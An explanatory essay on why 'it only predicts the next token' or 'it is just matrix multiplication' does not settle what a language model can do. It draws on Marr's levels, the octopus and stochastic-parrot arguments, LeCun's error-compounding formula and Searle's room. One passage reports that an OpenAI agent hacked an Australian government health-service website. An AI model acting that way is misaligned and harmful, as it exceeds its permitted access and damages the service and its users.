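# Training objective and learned algorithm: what "it only predicts the next token" does and does not show

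## Loss functions, trained networks and Marr's three levels

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Engineers make the models by training a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, on a huge collection of text. The trained models can do much more than finish sentences. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) lists a gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad among their achievements.

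In arguments about language models, people often say that a model "only predicts the next token" (a token is a word or a piece of a word) or that it is "just matrix multiplication". Each description is roughly true of some aspect of the model. Many people conclude from such descriptions that a language model cannot reason, cannot plan or cannot be dangerous.

Scholars as well as newspaper columnists argue this way. Keller and Eisenmann quote the ethicist David Leslie, who says language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence" and therefore lack the basic capacities for semantics. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) uses the training method to argue for a narrower incapacity. Training treats a description of how to multiply and the question "what is 23 × 17?" as two unrelated pieces of text to complete, so on this argument a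 model learns to recite the method but not to carry it out. *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), an opinion piece in spiked, starts from computation instead of prediction. It argues that words like "thinks" and "reasons" make computational processes sound like human thought, and that an AI's "goals" are merely success conditions that software engineers specified.

The everyday version of the argument is that training rewarded the model for predicting the next token, a system can do only what its training rewarded, and therefore the model cannot reason. Most people who argue this way leave the second premise unstated, though the conclusion depends on it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the "redescription fallacy" and find two mistakes in it. It leaves out the later training that developers add for other aims, and it treats the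 objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

An argument with a missing premise can still have a true conclusion. Somebody might supply a better premise, and Millière and Buckner accept that facts about an untrained model can settle some questions in advance. For example, complexity theory gives provable bounds on what certain network designs can compute. Judging any such argument requires understanding both what training rewards and what it produces.

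### Tokens and the loss

Before a model receives any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with a number. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one common type of tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. A token need not mean anything by itself, as "appiness" shows.

For each position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying these conditional probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. A model that predicts one token at a time is therefore also a model of entire texts.

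Training needs a number that measures how good the predictions are. That number is the loss, and the formula for it is the training objective. For next-token prediction the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the actual token at position $i$, $N$ is the number of positions, and $\theta$ is the set of the network's adjustable numbers. The loss is the average surprisal, or negative log probability, of the actual tokens under the model. For example, the training text might follow "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.7$, or about 0.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.01, and 0 at 1.

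Under this formula, a model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the real frequencies, which the description "predicts the most likely word" obscures. Suppose that "Paris" follows the phrase in eight cases out of ten, and that in the other two the next word is "a", as in "a city of two million". A model that gives "Paris" 0.8 and "a" 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50 nats. A more confident model, with 0.9 and 0.1, has a higher average loss of 0.54, so the objective rewards well-calibrated uncertainty as well as right answers.

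At each position, the loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If that probability was 0.7, the loss is the same however the model divided the remaining 0.3 among "Lyon", "a" and "banana", and however it computed the 0.7.

### Training and the forward pass

The adjustable numbers in a network are its weights, and large models have billions of them. Training is a search through the possible settings of these weights for one with a low loss. It starts from random values. The training program takes a batch of text, runs the network on it, computes the loss, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss, and how steeply. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

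$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes, one per weight, and $\eta$ is the step size. The program repeats this step over an enormous number of batches. This method is called gradient descent.

One run of the network from input to output is a forward pass, during which the weights stay fixed. First the network looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The *Lecture Notes* write even this lookup as a matrix operation: the table of vectors multiplied by a column that is zero everywhere except at the token's own place. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates a token's vector with a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both sports and animals and drop the animal ones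 if "baseball" came earlier. A second operation, the feed-forward step, transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Most of this computation is matrix multiplication, so the second everyday description is close to accurate, but it leaves out the simple nonlinear steps in between. Attention uses a softmax to set its mixing weights, and the feed-forward step applies an activation function, which might, for instance, replace every negative number with zero. These steps take little compute, but they are necessary because any number of matrices applied in sequence with nothing in between is equivalent to one matrix.

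The training loop doesn't specify how the network should get from the words to the probabilities. The gradient calculation runs backwards through every layer, but only to find which changes would lower the loss, and the loss measures only the output. Two networks that produce the same probabilities get the same loss, whatever happens inside them.

This score can be used to compare very different procedures. Nair (2023) describes an old one, the n-gram model, which is little more than a table of word counts. To continue "I take my coffee with cream and", a bigram model looks up which words most often followed "and" in its training text. A trigram model looks up what followed "cream and", so it is more likely to predict "sugar". Models like these were the state of the art until the 2010s. They predict the next token in exactly the same sense as a modern network, and the same formula can score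 both.

Suppose a training text consists of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 sums. One network stores all 10,000 answers, and another adds digit by digit and carries. If both give every correct answer a probability of 1, both have zero loss on those answers, so the loss does not distinguish them. Given 347 + 285, however, the network that carries may well get 632, while the other has no stored answer. This difference comes from their procedures, which the loss did not specify.

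In real training, the network's design, the text and the search all make some procedures easier to reach than others, but no engineer writes the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older AI systems, which were built from explicitly programmed rules, with language models, where the algorithms and representations come out of training and researchers have to discover them afterwards.

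### Marr's cash register

Brain researchers met the same difficulty much earlier. They could record from single nerve cells and still not know what those cells were for. In *Vision*, David Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who worked on sight, compared trying to understand perception through neurons alone to trying to understand bird flight through feathers alone. The structure of a feather makes no sense without aerodynamics. Marr proposed that a full understanding of any information-processing machine requires three kinds of explanation, a scheme that became a standard tool of cognitive science. He introduced it with the example of a supermarket cash register.

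The first is the computational level, which covers what the machine does and why that is the right thing to do. A cash register adds, and Marr derives the reason from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. In mathematical terms, these are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. Marr says that together they define addition, which is a slight overstatement. Combining two prices as $\sqrt[3]{a^3 + b^3}$ also satisfies all four rules, but would charge 1.26 dollars for two one-dollar items. The shop needs a further rule to exclude it, so even a careful statement of what a machine is for can leave open which function it computes.

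The algorithmic level covers how the machine does it, which includes the representation (how quantities are written down) and the procedure for transforming them. Cash registers usually represent numbers as decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first, and carry when a column exceeds 9, but other representations and procedures would also work. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some operations easy and others hard. For example, powers of ten are easier to recognize in decimal than in binary, and multiplication is hard in Roman numerals.

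Even with the notation fixed, several procedures give the same sum. To add 47 and 38, a child can work from the right, adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. A shopkeeper might add the tens to get 70 and the units to get 15, then combine them. Someone else might round 38 up to 40, get 87 and subtract 2. All three get 85, but their procedures differ in speed, in how much they require a person to remember, and in the mistakes they tend to produce. The child may forget to carry the 1, and the person who rounds may forget to subtract the 2. Marr applied this to the study of vision. He observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, so patterns of error helped to show which algorithm the brain was using.

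Marr's third level is the implementational one, the physical machinery. Both gears and transistors can carry a digit. The child with a pencil may be following the same algorithm as the electronic register, even though they have nothing physical in common. Marr's favourite example is a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children. It played noughts and crosses without ever losing.

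In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, Love (2015) applies Marr's levels to a digital computer, where the computational level is the program's specification, the algorithmic level is the program, and the implementational level is the hardware. Love adds that infinitely many programs can accomplish the same task. The levels are still related, however. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, which presents an earlier version of the scheme with four levels, Marr (1976) wrote that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. In *Vision*, he describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely".

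The loose coupling between Marr's levels matters for arguments about what a machine cannot do. Marr answered the objection that brains and computers must be fundamentally different because brains work in parallel and computers serially. He replied that this is a difference between algorithms, and that anything programmed in parallel can be rewritten to run serially, so it gives no reason to think that a computer could not perform the same tasks. Similarly, the phrase "just matrix multiplication" describes how the machine works at the lowest level. Showing that this limits the tasks it can perform takes a further argument about what machinery of that kind can and cannot carry out.

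Critics and defenders of machine learning can talk past each other for the same reason. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) discuss the complaint that DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, does not really know what a paddle or a ball is. This could mean that DQN had the wrong goal, since its training rewarded points and never the recognition of objects. It could also mean that the network was a poor way to represent objects. The first complaint calls for a different objective and the second for a different architecture, so answering one does not answer the other.

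### Objective, function, algorithm, arithmetic

The word "algorithm" is ambiguous here. When Hamrick and Mohamed place DQN's algorithm on Marr's middle level, they mean the learning rule engineers used to train it. Keller and Eisenmann at one point use the word for the series of matrix multiplications that turns input into output. Neither is the procedure that a particular network learns in training, such as carrying digits or looking up a stored sum. The table separates four things that people confuse in casual talk, using the small network trained on sums as the example.

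| Item | What it is | In a network trained on sums below 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The number that training pushes down | Average surprise at the correct answer |
| Function computed | The mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained network actually carries out | The probabilities it gives for every sum, including wrong ones and sums it never met |
| Learned algorithm | The representations and steps by which it gets from input to output | A stored table, or carrying, or some mixture |
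| Arithmetic | The operations the hardware performs | Matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear steps |

The learned algorithm belongs at Marr's algorithmic level and the arithmetic at the implementational level. Ku and colleagues put the training objective at the computational level, but other writers dispute this.

The function a trained network computes matches its objective less often than people expect. The network can fall short of the standard the objective sets. The objective also covers only the training text, while the function covers any input a user might type. A network with a near-perfect score on sums below 100 still computes something when asked for 347 + 285, but we can't tell from the score what it computes.

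The same arithmetic operations can also compute different functions. Suppose an artificial neuron takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. If both weights are 0.6, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If both weights are 1.1, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes "or". The operations are the same in both cases, and the hardware can be too. A description of the operations must therefore include the values of the weights to determine which function the neuron computes.

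"It predicts the next token" can also describe the form of a model's output. This description stays true after training, since the model still outputs probabilities over tokens, but it fits a great many functions. A network that continues a chess record with strong moves and one that continues it with illegal moves both output token probabilities, though only the first can play chess.

Good answers do not reveal a network's algorithm any more than its training objective does, so the separation between objective and algorithm counts against enthusiasts as well as sceptics. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses commentaries by the linguists Resnik, Nair and Phillips, who point out that matching people's language behaviour at the computational level is not enough to show that a model processes sentences the way people do. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*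 (2025) adds that symbols and rules can remain useful for describing what problem a system solves, even if the system contains no such rules.

### Capability, understanding and consciousness

The claims that a language model cannot reason, plan or be dangerous are claims about capability, meaning what a system can reliably do, judged by its behaviour. Reliability matters because a single result can overstate or understate a system's ability. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, how a system does on a given occasion, and competence, its underlying ability. A model may pass a test because the answers were in its training text, then fail when someone changes a trivial detail. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Evidence of a capability therefore has to come from new problems and controlled variations, and where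 possible from examining the network's internals.

Whether a machine understands a subject depends on what "understand" means. Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework by Chen and colleagues that separates two kinds of account. On ability-based accounts, a machine understands a subject if it behaves well enough across it, so understanding is close to capability. On model-based accounts, the machine also needs satisfactory internal representations of the subject, and whether it has them is a question about the learned algorithm.

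Whether a model is conscious is a further question. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, and access consciousness, the availability of information to many parts of a system at once. Masley's argument that current models can think and understand does not assume that they have phenomenal consciousness. A person can reject that argument and still accept every measurement of what the models can do.

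The piece in *spiked* cites a *Financial Times* report that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health-service website, and calls the hack a serious breach. It also denies that such systems have understanding, desire or intention. These positions are compatible, because the first is about what the agent did and the second is about how to describe the process that did it.

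## The case that the training objective limits what a model can do

The everyday argument lacks a premise that links a model's training to its abilities. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, offered a careful one in their 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU*. They argued that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". If they are right, we can know without testing that a larger model trained only on form would not learn meaning either.

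By form, Bender and Koller mean the observable side of language: ink on a page, sounds, the bytes in a text file. By meaning they mean a relation between forms and something outside language. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of things that speakers intend to convey, then meaning is a set of pairs,

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

and to understand an expression $e$ is to find the intent $i$ that goes with it. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window, a solid object that is no part of the sentence. The thing outside language can also be abstract, such as a bank account or a computer's file system.

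On this definition, a text collection contains $e$'s but no $i$'s. A learner that has only text can find out which expressions tend to occur together, but it never gets an example of an $e$ paired with an $i$, which is what it is supposed to learn.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns. After listening long enough, it can closely predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

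O handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it turned out. O cannot build one because it does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it may avoid detection by sending the kind of compliment B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O cannot give useful help, and A would notice the deception if there were time.

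Bender and Koller say that O's messages in the small talk made sense only because A read sense into them. They add a second thought experiment to show that the octopus's intelligence isn't the issue. In it, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees the output of any program. Asking this model to execute a program and give its output would therefore be unfair. They also cite findings that English-learning infants picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from television or radio, and that Dutch children who watched German television did not necessarily learn German.

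Bender and Koller argued that the amount of text O sees makes no difference in principle. They considered whether O, with enough text, could keep up the impersonation without learning meaning. They objected that O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and responses, because people constantly find new things to say.

That reply assumes that O's learned algorithm works by memorizing pairs. Memorization can produce good responses, but a network that carries digits can add new numbers without a stored answer. Whether O needs an infinite list depends on what procedure it learned from the cable, and we can't tell that from the story.

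O also has very little to learn from in the story, since it has heard only two islanders chatting, and they apparently never discussed bears. If the cable had carried every survival manual and every hunter's memoir, O could tell A to shout, back away slowly and sharpen the longest stick. That advice would help A, even though O might still not understand the word "bear" by Bender and Koller's definition.

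### "It can't have been"

The argument became famous through *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mostly about the risks of ever larger language models: their energy use, biased and undocumented training data, and the harm that fluent text can do when nobody is accountable for it. Bender and colleagues define a language model by its training task, as a system that learns to predict strings of text. This definition covers both old n-gram tables and modern transformers (the network design behind today's models). They note that transformers take in far more context, but when they summarize how these systems differ, they list the size of the training data and the spheres of influence the systems can affect, and don't mention the procedures the systems learn.

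In the best-known passage, Bender and colleagues deny that a language model's text is based on an intention to communicate, "any model of the world" or a model of what the reader is thinking. They say this is impossible because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and the machine cannot do that either. They conclude that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Stochastic means governed by chance.

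The reason Bender and colleagues give, that a system has had no practice at sharing thoughts with a listener, supports only part of their conclusion. It bears on whether the system has communicative intent or models the reader, but not obviously on whether it can model the world. For that, they need the point they take from the octopus paper, that training data is "only form". Even this point does not settle the question, because a system might learn how things in the world are arranged without learning which words refer to which things.

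Suppose A and B report the height of the tide to each other every hour. To predict the next report as well as possible, O would have to track a cycle of about 12 hours and 25 minutes, which is a fact about the moon and the sea. O could learn this cycle from the numbers alone, and so have a small model of the world, without ever connecting the word "tide" to the water overhead. Researchers have looked for structures like this inside small networks, so experiments can test whether networks learn them.

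Salvaggio (2026), a sympathetic reader who goes through the passage sentence by sentence, defends its claim about listeners. Salvaggio argues that, although the internet is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners, the text preserves only the surface of those exchanges and not the intent behind them, and compares the model to a dog, which can go to church but cannot be Catholic. Salvaggio would grant the system a model of its own closed world, built from how people speak. Salvaggio finds the denial about the reader's state of mind hardest to accept, because companies tune their models with human feedback to suit an imagined reader.

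Bender and colleagues also explain why the output would seem meaningful even if it weren't. Readers make sense of words by imagining who wrote them and why, and they do this automatically, even when nobody wrote them. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the effect to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when a secretary using the program asked him to leave the room for privacy.

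This explanation is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot understands. It explains conversation much better than it explains results that people can check without interpretation. A reader can imagine a kind therapist behind a canned question, but whether a program runs doesn't depend on what the reader imagines.

In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues say that removing accidental clues from tests can expose a model's lack of understanding. One study they cite, by Niven and Kao (2019), did this with BERT, a language model from Google. BERT had to choose which of two assumptions would make a given argument work. It scored up to 77%, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that it was relying on clues such as the word "not", which appeared more often in right answers. When they added a mirrored copy of each problem, with the claim negated and the right answer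 switched, the clues no longer helped and BERT did no better than guessing.

Results like this are strong evidence about BERT on that task, since they identify the shortcut and show what happens without it, but they can't support the a priori claim. If failing the mirrored test counts against understanding, then passing it must count in favour, and a later network with the same kind of training might pass.

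### Data, objective and the missing link to tasks

The full argument is below, including the inference about capability that many people add. The label after each premise shows its basis.

1. To understand language is to map it to something outside language. (Definition)
2. Training text contains linguistic form and nothing outside it. (Data)
3. Training rewards a model only for predicting that text. (Objective)
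4. A learner cannot acquire a mapping that its data lack and its training does not reward. (Data and objective)
5. Therefore the model does not learn what language means and, in the 2021 version, has no model of the world.
6. Some tasks require understanding in this sense. (A claim about the tasks)
7. Therefore the model cannot do those tasks reliably.

The case depends far more on the training data than on the training objective. Bender and Koller wrote that language modelling cannot lead to meaning "because it only uses form as training data". Bender told TIME that expecting a system "to learn stuff that's not in its training data" is expecting magic. BERT was trained to fill in blanks in the middle of a sentence rather than to predict the next word, and Bender and colleagues still count it as a language model. Replacing one text-prediction objective with another doesn't affect the argument,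 but adding tokens that encode photographs undermines the premise that the data contain only form, even if the model still predicts the next token. Bender and Koller accepted this in 2020, when they allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its data connected language to something else. Their argument therefore gives little support to the slogan "it only predicts the next token", which is about the objective.

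Two of the 2021 authors have since explained what they meant. In March 2026 Margaret Mitchell published *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarizes one of the post's main points, that the phrase applies to language models and not to the larger "AI systems" that companies build around them. A commenter there quotes Mitchell as saying that "parroting" refers to how a model learns, by following text piece by piece and being rewarded for predicting the next piece correctly. It does not mean verbatim playback. Mitchell also warns that people who experience something human-like in a system's output jump to conclusions about the mechanism behind it.

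In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (May 2026), Bender clarified that "stochastic parrot" describes language models and is not an empirical hypothesis about them. Bender also granted that multimodal models, which learn from images or sound as well as text, may meet the definition of understanding as a mapping from language to something outside it, though only thinly. For example, linking the word "dog" to photographs of dogs connects language to something outside it, but this is far less than what the two islanders share.

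If the phrase is a description of this kind, no test result can refute it, but it also gives no reason to expect any particular result. People who use it to forecast what models will fail at therefore need a further argument. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* counts at least seven different claims that people make with the phrase. These include that a model is merely a table of transition probabilities between tokens, that it lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning, and that it cannot take responsibility for its words, which could be true even of a system that never made a mistake.

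Some critics of AI now keep the "stochastic parrot" metaphor but no longer claim that the models are incapable. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, calls the metaphor close to perfect but says that sceptics who deny the models are useful are wrong. Its account of training, in which the model makes notes in a "statistical word ledger", fits an n-gram table better than a neural network. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) say the issue is in what sense language models work and who loses by it, rather than whether they work.

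### From meaning to capability

Press coverage often turns the claim about meaning into a claim about capability. In the *Atlantic* article *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, Harper (2025) wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all" and that they produce writing by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", not by thinking. These statements are about understanding and thought, but Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), reports that Harper keeps promoting the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will transform employment in the short term. Piper mainly objects that Harper's description no longer fits models that have gone through post-training.

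Even if Harper's description were accurate, it would not settle the question about jobs. An employer who wants invoices sorted or software repaired pays for the result. Harper can conclude "it won't replace the clerk" from "it doesn't understand" only if clerical work requires the kind of understanding the models lack, and someone would have to defend that premise task by task.

Bender's encyclopedia article illustrates what such a defence could look like with an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence." If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" most likely refers to the protestors instead of the police. A translator into French has to know which group is meant, because the French pronoun depends on it. Bender says that a system can approximate the choice from surface patterns in text, but that in general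 the choice requires social knowledge and an understanding of the meaning. This is the right kind of premise, because it specifies a task and a reason for failure. However, the concession about surface patterns weakens it considerably, because text contains a lot of evidence about what police fear and what protestors advocate. How far the approximation extends has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the definition of understanding.

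Bender has also made a much stronger claim about reliability. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in which Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that shows a random answer when shaken. Read literally, this is easy to check by shuffling a list of questions after they have been answered. The toy would score about as well as before, because its answers have nothing to do with the questions, but a language model that usually names the right capital for each country would score far worse. A more charitable reading is that models are not trained to produce true statements, so any truth in the output is a by-product. That may be so, but a by-product can be regular, and users need to know how regular it is to judge how far to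 trust the model.

In the encyclopedia article, Bender makes a more cautious point about evidence. According to Bender, people who claim that a model can reason are extrapolating from scores on a limited set of tests, and their claims remain unsupported without a theory of how the system beats chance. Asking for that theory is reasonable, and it means asking how the learned algorithm works. Bender also offers another hypothesis, that the system is modelling how words are distributed in text and the people testing it interpret this as reasoning. But a system might model the distribution of words by a procedure that deserves to be called reasoning. Bender's hypothesis competes with the claim of reasoning only if the system's procedure doesn't deserve that name.

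### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has a separate argument that does not depend on meaning at all. LeCun has presented it in talks since 2023. It concerns autoregressive generation, the way a model writes one token at a time and takes each token back in as input. Picture all possible texts as a branching tree, in which the acceptable answers occupy a small part. At each token the model has some probability $e$ of stepping out of that part, and once outside it cannot return. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is still acceptable at the end is then

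$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If each token has an independent 1 in 100 chance of making an answer wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance. Better models make fewer errors, so their accuracy falls more slowly, but it still falls as answers get longer.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
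| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concludes that only a major redesign can fix the problem, and favours systems that plan an answer in an abstract form before putting it into words.

The arithmetic is correct, so the conclusion depends on $e$ and on the two assumptions built into the formula. The loss does not measure $e$. A model that continues "The capital of France is" with "a city of two million" produces a less likely continuation, but still an acceptable one. An error in LeCun's sense is a token after which no acceptable answer is possible, and such tokens may be much rarer than unlikely ones.

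The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token of every answer. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of questions and errs at a rate of 0.02 per token on the other half. Its average rate is still 0.01, but 57% of its 100-token answers are right, compared with the 37% the formula predicts. At 1,000 tokens, 50% are right, compared with a predicted 0.004%. When errors cluster in hard questions, the average rate is a poor guide to whether a long answer will be right.

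Dependence can also make matters worse. During pretraining, a model always predicts the next token of text written by someone else, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. After one mistake, it is continuing unfamiliar text, which may make another mistake more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied this problem in machines that learn by imitating an expert, such as a program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver. They showed that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. This problem makes the training objective relevant to LeCun's argument, which otherwise applies to anything that writes in sequence and cannot revise, including a person.

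The assumption that errors are permanent does most of the work. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong has a probability $r$ of getting back on track at each later token, for instance by noticing a slip in its working and redoing the step. The chance of being on track after $n$ tokens becomes

$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $e$ at 0.01 and $r$ at 0.05, the expression gives about 83% at both 100 and 1,000 tokens. The exponential decline is gone, although the model makes errors as often as before. When $r$ is zero, the expression reduces to LeCun's formula.

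A model can recover from an error only where earlier tokens can be wrong without spoiling the result. This is true of a chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer, because only the answer has to be right. It is also true of any task with an outside check. If each attempt succeeds 37% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 99% of the time, and a reliable test can pick it out. Piper describes a simple case in The Argument, in which a video game crashed after Anthropic's model Claude had edited its code. Claude found a screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and changed the code, and the game then ran. LeCun's formula applies in full when every token is final and nobody checks the result, as when a model enters a long account number straight into a payment.

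## The case from matrix arithmetic, and what the architecture proves

The other everyday description of a language model, that it is "just maths" or "just matrix multiplication", refers to the machinery and leaves out training. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a well-known version in a June 2023 manifesto, where he wrote that AI is "math – code – computers, built by people, owned by people" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He was answering the fear that AI would decide to kill humanity, and he contrasted software with animals, which evolution has primed to fight for survival.

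Andreessen's argument is therefore about motives. It gives no reason to think that mathematics can't do much, and Andreessen clearly doesn't think that, since his manifesto's main claim is that AI will save the world (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). Anyone who uses the phrase to deny that a model can reason or plan also has to assume that no machine built from such operations could do so, and Andreessen did not supply that premise. Even the step from "no motives" to "no danger" needs more support, because a program that finds security holes is just as useful to an attacker if it has no motives.

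### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle made a much more careful argument about what computation cannot achieve in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle looks up the shapes in the rule book, copies the characters it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so running the program cannot be enough to understand Chinese.

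Searle later stated the argument as three premises. Programs are formal: they manipulate symbols by their shape (syntax). Minds have contents, such as thoughts about rice or the weather (semantics). Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics. He concluded that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Searle's argument applies to matrix multiplication as well as to rule books. He could sit in the room with a language model's weights and work out each token with a pencil. At one addition or multiplication per second, a model with 100 billion weights would take him more than 6,000 years per token, but the argument does not depend on speed.

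The best-known objection is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and baskets understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorize the rules and work outdoors, so that there would be no system apart from him, and he still wouldn't understand. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the question of capability doesn't depend on the answer, because the story assumes that the room answers questions as well as a native speaker does. Searle's argument needs the room to succeed at every task, unlike Bender and Koller's octopus, which eventually meets one it cannot do, because he wanted to show that even perfect performance does not amount to understanding.

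Searle also remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. But when the product of a task is information, unlike rain, a good enough simulation produces the real thing. A simulation of somebody adding up a bill produces the actual total, and a simulated chess player can beat a real one. The same is true of proofs, travel plans and computer programs. Searle's argument does not imply that producing them well requires understanding.

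### The same operations with different weights

Comparing a transformer before and after training directly tests whether the type of arithmetic decides what a network can do. Suppose an engineer builds a transformer with random weights and asks it for a program that sorts a list. The network looks up vectors, multiplies matrices, applies softmaxes and produces a random string of word fragments and punctuation. The engineer then trains the network and repeats the request. The trained network performs the same operations for each token, in the same order and the same number of times, but now writes a working program.

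The two networks have very different losses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a network that gives every token the same probability has a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8 nats. Large trained models reach about 2 nats on ordinary text, which corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of about 1 in 7 instead of 1 in 50,000.

The capabilities changed while the type of arithmetic stayed the same, so the type of arithmetic does not show which capabilities a network has. Enthusiasts cannot infer capability from architecture either, because a network can have the same architecture as a capable one without being capable itself.

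The weights are part of the maths too, so "just maths" covers everything that training produced, including any procedure for sorting lists or proving theorems. To conclude that the model cannot reason, a critic would have to find out what the weights compute.

A recent result about matrix multiplication is a good example. The usual school method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes on the order of $n^3$ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about $n^{2.81}$, and mathematicians have since looked for the smallest possible exponent, which many expected to be 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recounts that OpenAI's AI proved in October that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and that on 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no lower exponent is. Most of the computation behind a result like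 this is matrix multiplication, but an untrained network of the same design could have multiplied just as many matrices without proving anything.

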